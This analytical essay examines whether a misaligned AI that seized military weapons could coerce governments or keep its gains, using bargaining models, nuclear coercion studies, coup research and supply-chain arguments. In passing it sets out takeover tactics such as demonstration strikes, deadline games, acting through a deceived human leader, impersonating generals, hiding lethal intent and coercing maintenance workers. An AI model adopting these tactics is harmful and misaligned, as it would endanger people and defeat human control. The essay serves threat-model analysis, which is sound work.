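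A threat also has to come with a believable promise to withhold the harm if the target gives in, because a target that expects the same harm either way has no reason to give in. And there must be some outcome that both sides prefer to the threatened harm, which there may not be if the AI wants everyone dead.

In a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make someone act, as in "hand over the fuel depot." Deterrence is meant to stop someone from acting, as in "leave my servers alone," and can continue indefinitely. Compellence needs a deadline, which Schelling saw was awkward to set: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." When the captor's weapons are wearing out, compliance becomes unnecessary sooner.

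### How long a target would have to stall

Suppose a government would lose 40 units by complying with a demand and 100 if the captor carried out its threat. The government thinks there is an even chance that the captor would do so if it refused. Refusing on the first day therefore has an expected loss of 50, so the government does better by complying.

Now let the harm the captor can do shrink with a time constant of 5 days, as in the earlier model of attacks. After about 1.1 days the expected cost of refusing has fallen to 40, and from then on the government does better by refusing. In general, refusal becomes the better choice after this many days:

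τ × ln(pH / C)

Here p is the probability that the captor will carry out the threat, H is the harm the captor could do on the first day, C is what the target would lose by complying, and ln is the natural logarithm. If pH is smaller than C, the target should refuse at once.

| Change to the example | Days until refusing is better |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.1 |
| The target is certain the threat is real | 4.6 |
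| Complying costs 10 instead of 40 | 8.0 |
| The target believes the time constant is 50 days | 11.2 |
| The threatened harm is ten times as great | 12.6 |

A government that can stall for a little over a day should therefore do so. It could ask the captor to clarify its demands, say that only the legislature can accept them, or comply with a small part of them.

Stalling works only if the captor lets the deadline pass, however. If the captor demands an answer within twelve hours and will strike as soon as the government refuses, the expected loss from refusing is still about 45, and the government should comply. But the captor can't threaten anyone with a missile it has already fired. Schelling noted that someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless others move will have trouble being believed until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. A captor with one big threat therefore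 has a reason to extend its deadline, and a government that guesses this will stall.

Some attackers make a doubted threat more credible by doing a little harm at once and promising more. Suppose the captor uses a tenth of its weapons this way, and the government's belief in the threat rises from 50% to 90%. The harm the remaining weapons could do falls from 100 to 90, but refusing becomes the government's better choice after about 3.5 days instead of 1.1. So a captor with doubtful credibility would probably start with a demonstration, and people would be harmed before any bargaining began.

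### Hidden decay and short deadlines

The captor would usually know more about the state of its weapons than the people it was threatening. If the government in the example believes the time constant is 50 days when it is really 5, it will keep complying until about day 11. On day 10 the captor could do only about 14 units of harm, but the government would still give up something worth 40 units to avoid it.

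The United States benefited from this kind of ignorance in August 1945. After it dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, President Truman threatened Japan with more. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) cites the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's finding that most of the Japanese cabinet expected many more atomic bombs if Japan did not surrender. But after the attack on Nagasaki, the United States had no third bomb ready to drop. The general in charge of the project reported on August 10 that the next would be ready after August 17 or 18, and Japan accepted the Allied terms before then. American factories were making more bombs, so the United States would soon have been able to carry out its threat, whereas an AI whose seized weapons had stopped working would not.

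People would have some ways to check whether the seized weapons still worked. The mechanics who had walked out would know when each aircraft was due for service, fuel crews would know roughly how much fuel was left, and satellites could count flights. Unused weapons would be harder to judge, because a missile the AI is saving looks the same as one that has failed. Iran's falling launch numbers were hard to interpret for the same reason. A government that wrongly decides the weapons have failed, and so refuses the AI's demands too early, would suffer the full harm.

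The captor can also choose which weapons to threaten with. It could let its aircraft fail and keep its longer-lasting missiles in reserve. Its usability window for threats would then be much longer than its window for an air campaign, unless someone destroyed the launchers first. The example's 5 days suit a captor that depends on aircraft but may be far too short for one with missiles.

A short deadline helps the captor by leaving less time for anyone to inspect wreckage, interview mechanics or consult allies. But governments also need time to comply. A president can, within an hour, order an army to stay in its barracks, but moving a division or handing over a factory takes days or weeks. Schelling argued that whoever makes an intense, short-lived threat has to make demands the target can meet just as quickly.

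Khrushchev's threats over West Berlin show how letting deadlines pass can weaken a threat. In 1958 and again in 1961, he demanded that American, British and French forces leave the city, and backed the demand with nuclear tests. According to Downes and Glaser, he repeatedly extended his deadlines and finally cancelled them, and American officials concluded that the threat was not very credible. Khrushchev could try again because his weapons were not wearing out. A captor that let several deadlines pass would have fewer working weapons each time, and its targets would believe it less.

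### Demands that outlast the threat

A government that gives in to a threat can change its mind once the weapons stop working. An AI whose seized weapons will soon fail would therefore seek concessions that the government cannot reverse.

The Soviet Union's threat to China in 1969 produced an almost worthless concession. The two countries had fought over an island in a border river, and Moscow wanted border talks. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. Word of this reached Mao, and Chinese leaders feared an imminent attack. China agreed to talks but conceded nothing in them. Downes and Glaser count this as a success because Moscow had demanded only negotiations. India did no better after the attack on its parliament in December 2001. It sent 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border and moved nuclear-capable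 missiles. Pakistan's president made superficial concessions and soon went back on them.

Schelling wrote that when compliance takes time, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from unreliable tribes in Gaul so that he would not need to send repeated expeditions. An AI with seized weapons might use control of a dam or a country's banking records in a similar way, but this would help only if that control outlasted the weapons.

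Venezuela is a recent case in which the attacker could strike again. On January 3, 2026, American forces struck targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. The raid lasted a few hours. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and the United States left most of the government in place. President Trump said that American forces were ready to launch a second, larger attack, and warned that Rodríguez could fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Within weeks her government had released some political prisoners, opened the oil industry further to private companies and begun working with the United States to sell Venezuelan oil.

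A few hours of force were followed by weeks of cooperation, but the United States kept warships and aircraft within reach after the raid. It needed to be able to strike again or apply other pressure, because a government sells oil month after month and could stop at any time. The raid is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for the view that a short window could be enough. A captor could perhaps carry out such a raid, but it would have trouble keeping warships and aircraft in place afterward.

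Venezuela's government also had reasons to cooperate besides fear of a second attack. The United States was already restricting the country's oil exports and could offer to ease its sanctions, and Rodríguez and her colleagues got to stay in office. Iran refused to capitulate under repeated and far heavier attacks, so even the ability to attack again does not guarantee compliance.

The captor could prevent later reversals by demanding irreversible concessions, but these usually harm the target more. A government could easily promise not to touch the captor's servers and then break the promise. Scrapping the bombers that could destroy the servers would be hard to undo within the year, so a government would resist it much more. In the example, the target refuses any demand that would harm it by more than 50, even on the first day, when the threat is strongest. The captor therefore has to find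 a concession small enough for the target to accept that also lasts long enough to be useful.

### Why neither side could trust a deal

In principle, there should be some deal that both sides prefer to a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that this is true of rational states under very broad conditions, because the two sides could share what fighting would destroy. He gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. Both sides may prefer a deal today, but one of them will have a reason to break it later, and no higher authority can enforce it.

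Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the main kinds of commitment problem all arise from large, rapid shifts in power. In one kind, two sides bargain over something that affects their future strength, as Britain and Germany did over Czechoslovakia in 1938. A concession strengthens the side that receives it, which can then demand more.

People would have this problem if the captor demanded fuel, factories, workers or computers. Suppose the government in the example gives up something worth 40 and thinks the captor may use it to rebuild and then extract another 40. If the chance of a second demand is above one in four, the expected loss from giving in is more than 50, and the government should refuse from the start. The captor might sincerely intend to stop after one demand, but it would have no good way to prove this. Schelling thought that a long record of keeping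 promises was about the only way to make such an assurance believable in advance, and an AI that has just turned its owners' weapons against them has a very bad record.

The captor would have a commitment problem too, because people could not credibly promise to leave it alone once its weapons had failed. Powell's basic model shows how this might push it into fighting. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it and leave the winner with the remaining 80. With fresh weapons the captor has a 60% chance of winning, so it can expect 48 from fighting, and the government can expect 32. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 58 for the captor and 42 for the government.

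In two weeks the captor's chance of winning will drop to 10%. The government could then expect 72 from a fight, so it would not let the captor keep more than 28. If the captor foresees this, it will fight now for an expected 48 instead of accepting 58 that will soon be cut to 28 or less. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out whatever the captor might gain during the two weeks, but it shows how the weapons' degradation can make a captor more dangerous at the start.

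A deal that kept the captor strong after its weapons failed would remove its reason to fight early. But the government has most reason to fear a captor with lasting strength. People could offer something in between, such as letting a copy of the AI keep running on computers they control. The captor would then have to trust them not to switch the copy off.

Powell's account of the 1930s suggests how a target might react as it learned more. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler, hoping to satisfy him. By 1939 British leaders were confident that nothing they were willing to give would be enough, and they went to war. Germany had grown stronger during the several years it took them to learn this. A captor in the early case would probably be growing weaker, so a government that wrongly gave in at first would have a better chance of recovering.

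### The record of nuclear threats

If the ability to do great harm were enough to make threats work, states with nuclear weapons should get their way more often than other states. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which a state demanded a change and threatened force. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

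Threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. The gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant after Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other differences, such as conventional strength and the importance of the dispute. The data therefore give no sign that nuclear weapons increase a threat's chance of success, though they do not show that the weapons reduce it.

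Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are ill-suited to coercion. The weapons are poor tools for seizing anything, since they tend to destroy it. Using them would do the coercing state enormous political damage. And that state's survival is rarely at stake, so targets doubt that it would accept the damage. In 1979 the United States had thousands of warheads but could not make Iran release the American embassy staff.

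Some of these reasons would apply less to a captor. It might expect people to shut it down if it backed off, so its survival would be at stake. It would have no allies to offend and might not care about the taboo against nuclear weapons. But its servers would depend on the same power grid as everyone else's. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that threats work better when the side making them could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the punishment with little harm to itself. A captor would better meet the second condition if it threatened cities far from its servers rather than the region it depended on.

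The main criticism of these figures is that states choose when to make threats. Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger made this point about the earlier paper in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). Using the same data, they agreed that success rates since 1945 were similar, with 10 successes in 49 attempts for nuclear states and 16 in 69 for other states. But nuclear states made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in every 16,000, so nuclear states succeeded far more often per opportunity. No nuclear state had ever tried to compel another with a larger arsenal.

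This may show only that most nuclear states are great powers, which have disputes all over the world. When Sechser and Fuhrmann modelled the decision to make a threat together with its outcome, they found that nuclear states were no more likely than other states to make one. The success rate per attempt also matters more to a captor, since it might have time for only one or two attempts.

Downes and Glaser object, more basically, that most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the later of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Even these are disputed. The Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria on the day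 of the Nagasaki bombing, and historians still argue about which did more to make Japan surrender. The United States also made concessions over Cuba, including a private promise to remove its missiles from Turkey.

Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but Downes and Glaser's way of sorting them is useful here. In most crises, each side knows what weapons the other has and could have backed out earlier. The sides that stay in are usually determined, and they have already considered most of what a nuclear threat would add. The target of a surprise threat has never weighed it, so Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage in destructive power to matter more. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the version in the journal *Security Studies*, repeats this argument.

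A captor's threat would very likely be a surprise, and people could not threaten its cities in return because it has none. This makes its position more like that of the United States facing Japan than that of Khrushchev facing the United States. But a surprise threat can still fail. In 1956 the Soviet Union suddenly threatened Britain and France with rockets if they did not stop their attack on Egypt. It could not yet carry out that threat, and British leaders do not seem to have worried about it much. They called off the attack mainly because of American economic pressure.

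People might also find a machine's threat easier to believe than a human's. National Affairs' *Credible threats* summarises survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public, set in an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. The researchers found that automating a nuclear threat could make it more credible and make people more willing to back down. But saying in a survey that one would back down is much easier than surrendering a country, and the imagined automated system belonged to a human government. An AI that can reason about its own interests could also decide to call off the strike, so its threat might be less credible than that of a simple device with no off switch.

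Repeating threats without acting on them may make them less credible. Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty-first century* cites a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Some commentators think these threats were bluffs but still discouraged Western countries from doing more for Ukraine. They did not make Ukraine surrender, however. An AI that had seized weapons might likewise find it easier to delay an attack on its servers than to make people hand something over.

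### Holding people off while the AI builds

Shulman thinks that delaying people could be enough. He told Patel that, in the branch of his scenario where the AIs move early, an AI whose biological weapons could kill most people in the world would have the bargaining power of a nuclear superpower. A government that discovered the takeover might want to destroy the server farms, but it would hesitate if the AI had shown what it could do in return. The AI would demand only that people not interfere while it built robots and factories that could survive without them. Shulman said the threat would not be enough by itself to take over everything, but it could hold off many countermeasures.

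Patel objected that governments would surely see that the AI was making the threat in order to take over, and so would rather lose most of their population than permanently lose all power to it.

Shulman replied that the choice would look less clear at the time. A government could accept certain death now, or survive and perhaps catch up with the AI later. The AI might also promise to treat people well, and nobody would know whether it would keep that promise. He added that the AI could offer valuable technology to those who cooperated and threaten individual leaders with assassination. A leader who expected to die that day might give in even if the country would do better by refusing.

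Patel argues that C, the cost of complying in the earlier formula, is in truth enormous. If a government believes that leaving the AI alone will end in permanent subjection, C may be larger than any harm the AI can threaten, and refusing is the better choice from the first hour. Shulman argues that the government will not be sure of this, so C will look smaller. Britain's conduct in the 1930s gives both arguments some support, since it accepted one demand after another and then fought.

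Unlike an AI that could make more biological weapons, though, an AI relying on seized weapons could not keep renewing its threat. Those weapons would have to keep people away for as long as the AI was building, probably years in the early case.

With a time constant of 5 days, no realistic threat seems able to coerce a target for a year, because making the threatened harm ten times worse adds only about 11.5 days to the time for which the target should comply. Seized nuclear missiles might remain an effective threat for much longer. If the expected harm on the first day is 1,000 times as bad for the target as complying, a time constant of about 53 days is enough for the threat to last a year. By then only one missile in a thousand would still work, but a government might give in to the threat of a single nuclear missile. The missiles can stand ready for long periods, although they need power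 and regular maintenance. People would also spend that year looking for ways to disable or destroy them.

Even this assumes that people think they would lose little by leaving the AI alone for a year. Each month they watched it build would make Patel's reading more convincing, while the weapons meant to hold them back grew weaker. The AI would do best if what it was building were hard to see or seemed harmless.

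The captor would also have to coerce every government that could reach its servers. Suppose it threatens four governments with the same weapons and would divide the harm among those that refuse. With the original numbers, a government that refuses alone expects harm of 50 and should comply. If two refuse, each expects only 25, which is better for both than complying. So each government should refuse if it is confident that at least one other will, and otherwise comply. The captor could then promise to fire everything at whichever government refused first. None of the four would want to go first, although the other three would be safe once the captor had fired.

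## Gains that last because others do not resist

An AI that seized weapons might not have to threaten every government and army unit. People often accept a new ruler because everyone around them seems to have done so already. Military coups depend on this, and they are a clear example of a few hours of force leading to years of rule.

A successful coup also solves the plotters' supply problem. They may start with a tenth of the army, but once the rest accepts them they have all of it, including the mechanics and fuel crews. Most coup leaders could not hold a country against everyone in it, but they don't have to if few people resist. Coups therefore count against the sceptic's third premise, that a captor keeps its gains only as long as it can defend them by force.

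### Why soldiers go along with a coup

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coups fail. The plotters who succeeded were mostly those who could make themselves look in control and certain to win.

Singh explains this as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, and those who back the loser may be killed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that soldiers on the ground have trouble telling whether a coup is succeeding. Units therefore try to guess what one another will do.

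Coup plotters try to make the outcome look settled. According to a review of Singh's book in Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". On Daniel Filan's podcast in August 2025 (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, described plotters who take over a radio station and announce a victory that is just about believable. He also described plotters who call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support.

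Singh's finding is a correlation, and plotters with real support would also find it easier to look in control. He found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, but generals command more troops and are also more convincing. So the evidence doesn't show how far plotters with almost no real support could get by bluffing.

### Ten units and two stable outcomes

Suppose an army has ten units besides the plotters' own, and each will resist only if it expects at least four others to. If every unit expects the others to resist, all ten will, and if every unit expects the others to stay in their barracks, none will. Both outcomes are stable because the expectations are self-fulfilling, so the old government could fall even if all ten units would prefer to keep it.

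The army is unlikely to stay divided for long. Suppose it has ten units, and each resists only if it sees at least four others openly resisting. If five are resisting, they continue and the other five join them. If only three are resisting, they give up. If four are resisting, the result depends on who moves first, because each of the four sees only three others and wants to stop, while the six waiting units see four and want to join.

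The plotters therefore only have to keep five of the ten units from finding out in time that they agree, rather than defeat all ten. An AI that had seized the army's communications might be very good at this, since it could cut units off from one another or tell each one that the rest had surrendered. But officers who knew that their network was compromised might not believe such messages, and they could send someone to ask a nearby unit in person.

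### When most of the force does nothing

Filan suggested to Davidson that a coup would be harder to start if a country's military AIs were as varied as people. Davidson replied that the plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of only 10% of them if the other 90% "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis. This is his judgement, and no one has tested it.

The ten-unit example shows why he could be right. If six of the units are automated and do nothing when their orders conflict, only four can resist, and each can count on at most three others. General resistance is then impossible, whatever the four prefer. If five are passive, resistance is still possible but needs all five of the others.

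Davidson was mainly thinking of human coup leaders. He notes that mature democracies have very few military coups, and that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another. In an army like that, everyone would resist a coup. Machines that replaced those soldiers would lack this shared expectation unless their designers built in something similar. A government could program its automated units to oppose any illegal seizure of power. But the machines would then have to judge which orders were legal, and an AI inside the command network could feed them false information.

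### Ghana's military government

Controlling the army may not be enough to keep power if the rest of society stops cooperating. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back. He gives no date, but his description best fits the junta that took over in 1972. Ghana, which has had about ten coups, is also the main example in Singh's book (Anderson 2016).

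Soldiers broke up student demonstrations and the government repeatedly closed the universities, but by 1977 nonviolent opposition from students, lawyers and other civilian groups was limiting what the junta could do, according to GhanaWeb's *The National Redemption Council Years, 1972-79*. That July, after repeated strikes by a coalition of professionals, the junta announced a timetable for civilian rule, with elections in June 1979. It hoped to keep a share of power through a "union government" of soldiers, police and civilians, and held a referendum on the idea (EAUMF's *March 30, 1978*).

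The strikes continued, and in July 1978 other officers removed the head of state, Ignatius Acheampong. GlobalSecurity's *1978* reports that soldiers overthrew his successor, Frederick Akuffo, in June 1979. The new rulers executed both men but let the elections go ahead, and Ghana had a constitutional government by the end of September.

Civilians who refused to cooperate helped to end military rule, though quarrels among the officers make it hard to say how much. The process was also slow, with more than two years between the timetable for the handover and the handover itself. The junta could survive that long because its soldiers still had food, fuel and barracks. An AI that had seized weapons but relied on human workers to power its servers might not survive two weeks if those workers went on strike.

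Davidson points out that soldiers come from the same society as everyone else, so a regime that is plainly failing has trouble forcing people to obey it. He thinks powerful AI could weaken this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In the early case, an AI might do the work of planners, tax officials and lawyers within days, but not that of power station crews or dockworkers. Professionals led the Ghanaian strikes, and an AI might manage without many of them, but a strike by mechanics would hurt it far more.

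### Land grabs between states

States also take things in the hope that nobody will fight to get them back. A fait accompli is a change imposed before others can respond, which they must then accept or make sacrifices to reverse. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2018) compares this to a robber who grabs a man's wallet, rather than shooting or threatening him, and bets that the man will not attack him to recover it. Altman's main example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

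States have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by making threats. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a public threat made a state give up territory. From 1945 onward, there were 82 land grabs and 2 successful threats, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Both sets of figures leave out failed threats, so they do not show that seizing land is more likely to succeed than making a threat.

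It is less clear how often the land grabs lasted. The National Interest explains that 28 of the 112 land grabs Altman counted were immediate attempts by the victim to retake lost land. In two-thirds of the other 84, the victim did not fight back at once. But in another count, victims held back in only about a third of cases, and most attempts to reverse the loss succeeded. The counts may differ partly because of different definitions of a response. Attackers who expected an easy gain often give up when it proves difficult.

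Other countries rarely intervene when a state seizes an island. Altman lists 36 island seizures since 1918. Only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36 cases. This is a problem for sceptics who assume that others will always contest a captor's gains.

However, the gains in these cases were small. Altman's definition covers only limited gains, because a victim that stands to lose everything will fight. Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that states have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison. His latest book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises the book's finding that this kind of seizure is now the main form of conquest, and that misjudged seizures have started many of the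 wars since 1945.

Most of these attackers also had a working army after the seizure. Altman notes that a state can make a gain without a credible threat, but that credibility helps it keep the gain. Britain needed weeks to get a fleet to the Falklands in 1982, and Argentina surrendered about ten weeks after invading. If a captor's force shrank with a time constant of 5 days, as in the earlier examples, less than 2% of it would be left after three weeks, so an opponent that needed weeks to arrive would be no worse off for the delay.

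An AI that seized weapons could try to make its gain look limited. It might hold one remote server site, stop shooting and demand nothing. Governments with wrecked power grids might then decide to deal with it later. This would work only if they believed the AI would stop there, and the site would still need electricity and repairs.

### Whether people would accept an AI ruler

Most soldiers can accept either outcome of an ordinary coup. The new government needs an army too, so those who back the winner usually keep their jobs. Soldiers might expect to have no acceptable place under a misaligned AI, which would make them more willing to resist.

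Suppose a soldier values being on the winning side at 100 if the old government survives and at 60 if the plotters win, and values being on the losing side at 0. If p is the chance that resistance succeeds, resisting is worth 100p and joining the plotters is worth 60(1 − p), so the soldier should resist if p is above 37.5%. If the soldier expects life under an AI to be worth only 10, the threshold falls to about 9%. If the soldier expects it to be worth 0, any chance of success is enough.

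If the units in the ten-unit example were more willing to resist, so that each needed to expect only one other to resist instead of four, any two that started resisting would bring in the other eight. All ten could still give in if each thought no other would resist, but this outcome would be much easier to upset.

Singh also found that the results of coups in a country are linked over time. No AI has ever taken over a country, so soldiers would have no earlier case to make them expect the AI to win. They would also be watching its weapons. An AI that looked unbeatable on the first day would look much weaker on the tenth if most of its aircraft had stopped flying, and each unit would know that the others had noticed too.

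All of this assumes that people know they are facing a misaligned AI and expect it to treat them badly. But the AI could promise to treat them well, as in Shulman's scenario. Someone who thought the promise had a fair chance of being kept might value life under the AI at 50 instead of 10, and would be almost as ready to give in as a soldier in an ordinary coup. People who are certain they will be killed have the most reason to resist, so an AI that planned to kill everyone would have a strong reason to hide that plan.

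### Acting through a human leader

The AI could also let people think they faced an ordinary human coup. Davidson described a president who orders the military to deploy AI that obeys him personally, arguing that soldiers already follow the commander-in-chief. The president would probably use as little force as possible so that people still saw his rule as legitimate. If he wrongly believed the AI was loyal to him, he would be making it easier for the AI to take over.

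Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report *AI-enabled coups*. In an online discussion of it, one participant argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the leader has to trust the AI with the takeover and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time.

In this situation, soldiers and officials would be asking whether the president was going to win, not what the AI wanted. If they thought he was, they would keep fuelling and repairing the weapons, and the weapons would stay usable for as long as they did. This is probably the captor's best way around the supply problem.

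For an AI to gain lasting power through a president's coup, the president must be able to win and must not find out what the AI is really doing. The AI must also stay hidden until it no longer depends on the people doing the work. If it openly disobeyed the president too early, he and his supporters would have the same reasons to resist as everyone else, and they would know where the weapons were.

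The AI might instead invent a leader, or imitate a real general in calls and video. Davidson suspects that AI could become very persuasive. He recalled a Reddit experiment in which AI-written arguments ranked near the top for changing people's minds. Fooling an army for several days would be much harder than changing a stranger's mind, because the general's staff could ask him in person.

### If other automated forces stay passive

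A misaligned AI might also benefit if the automated forces it had not seized did nothing. This assumes that those forces make up a large share of the military, that they stop when their orders conflict, and that people cannot quickly take manual control. These assumptions do not yet hold for most armies, where people still operate the weapons and could choose to resist.

Even if the machines stayed passive, a captor would gain less than a human coup leader. A general who wins a coup becomes the recognised commander, and the idle nine-tenths of the force then obeys him. A captor would still need the passive machines to accept its orders. Otherwise they would remain intact, and the people who maintain them would still be willing to work.

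Suppose the captor has seized a tenth of the force and its share shrinks with a time constant of 5 days. The idle machines outnumber its own by 9 to 1 at the start and by 18 to 1 after about three and a half days. People might hesitate to restart the idle machines, especially if these run software similar to what just turned against its owners. Engineers might need days or weeks to check the software or set up manual control, and the captor would have that long to find another source of strength.

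## What must take over when the weapons stop working

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, wrote that most attackers run out of strength before they win. In a chapter of *On War* (1832), reproduced in Bibliomania's *Culminating Point of the Attack*, he explains that an attacker uses up some of its force to make each gain and hopes to trade the gains for something in a peace settlement. A few attacks lead straight to peace, but more often the attacker reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where it has just enough force left to defend what it holds and wait. An attacker who goes past this point usually provokes a reaction much more violent than the original blow.

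Clausewitz's attacker can stop at the culminating point and dig in, because a defending army still gets food and recruits. A captor's force goes on shrinking while it waits. Suppose the captor starts with force F and needs force G to guard what it took. If its force declines with a time constant τ, as in the earlier examples, it can guard its gains for this long:

τ × ln(F / G)

If the seized weapons stop working with a time constant of 5 days and the captor starts with ten times the force it needs, it can hold on for about 11.5 days. Seizing twice as many weapons would add only three and a half days. If there is no peace by then, something other than those weapons has to do the guarding.

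Clausewitz also thought that attackers had trouble predicting the culminating point, because which side is stronger depends on so many things. A captor would probably know its own stocks well but would have to guess how fast people were recovering.

### What needs guarding

Some gains would last without weapons to protect them. An AI that expected a newer AI to replace it might use seized weapons to destroy that rival. If no copy survived, the rival would stay destroyed after the weapons stopped working. But the engineers who built the rival could build another, so the first AI might gain only months or years.

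Territory, factories and data centres need guarding, but they also need workers. A data centre would soon lose power if its captor kept everyone out.

Even if an AI used the weapons to permanently eliminate every rival, it would still need electricity the next day and new chips some years later.

### An AI that kills its own suppliers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI in today's world would doom itself by killing everyone. It was responding to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, and says the AI would probably lose this one too.

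AI systems run on grid electricity, and power plants need human operators and a steady supply of replacement parts that people make. GPUs, the processors that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these people would destroy its own supply of power and replacement chips.

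AI Impacts considers four objections. One is that the AI could work out how to do all of this itself. AI Impacts grants that it might, but the AI could not be confident without trying, and would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk a lot but not remove it, because making something like a computer chip also takes skills that most people lack.

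The AI could therefore practise first. AI Impacts replies that people would notice this much more easily than a hidden motive, since the AI would need a place to practise making chips or running its own power grid.

An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, and an AI without such goals has less reason to seize power or kill anyone. Still, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts concedes that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

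The remaining objection is that the AI could force or persuade skilled people to work for it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and that this seems much harder than winning over a small group in one place.

A reader commented that the post overstates the AI's problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long.

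For a captor, the comment is right about chips. If a data centre's processors failed evenly over seven years, an AI that could manage with a tenth of them would have enough for more than six years without replacing any. Electricity is a much more urgent problem, because a generator can run out of fuel within days.

The argument also applies mainly to an AI that kills nearly everyone. Like RAND's finding about extinction, it gives a captor a strong reason to leave power workers alive, but it does not show that they would stay free.

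### Workers under duress

Forcing the base's mechanics to work is probably the quickest way to replace lost sustainment, since they and their tools are already there. The AI could threaten them with the weapons they maintain.

Forcing people to maintain the weapons can work only if each weapon keeps more people at work than it needs for its own maintenance. The Afghan Black Hawks had about five contractors each. If a seized drone needed five full-time workers and could guard only four, the force would keep shrinking. One armed drone over a hangar could probably intimidate far more than five people, so this requirement looks manageable at a single base.

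Guarding workers looks harder once sites away from the base are counted. Workers at the refinery, the munitions plant and the parts factory also keep the drone flying, and each site would need its own guard day and night. If each drone actually needed 100 workers, spread over many sites, the captor might spend most of its force guarding them.

Coerced workers can produce weapons. Millions of forced labourers worked in Germany's war economy during the Second World War. But they did not usually maintain the weapons used to guard them. A mechanic forced to service the armed drone that guards him has an excellent opportunity to disable it.

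An AI might catch much of the bad work. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) describes a Hyundai factory in Singapore where robot dogs followed workers and recorded what they had done. An AI compared the recordings with a standard and raised an alarm if someone had made a mistake. But checking a car door is easier than checking for a crack inside an engine, and Hyundai's workers were presumably not trying to fool the system.

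Nobody seems to have counted how many people a captor would need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees. Cotra thinks the number matters a great deal for takeover, because if it fell to a few thousand, coerced people or defectors could be enough.

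She asked Lee about an AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, supplying the knowledge they lack. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but would still take tens of millions of people. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest.

Both guesses are about keeping a whole AI economy going. A captor that wanted only to run a few server buildings and a few hundred drones for a year could use existing stocks of parts and might get by with thousands of workers, though that is still a lot of people to guard with a force whose weapons have begun to fail.

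### Human allies

A captor would not have to guard people who helped it willingly. Shulman gave Patel the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who brought down large empires with tiny forces. Their weapons let them win local battles, but they were so outnumbered that they would have died in a straight fight against everyone. Groups that already hated the Aztec rulers joined them, and most of the army that overthrew the empire was local. The Spanish later subjugated their allies too.

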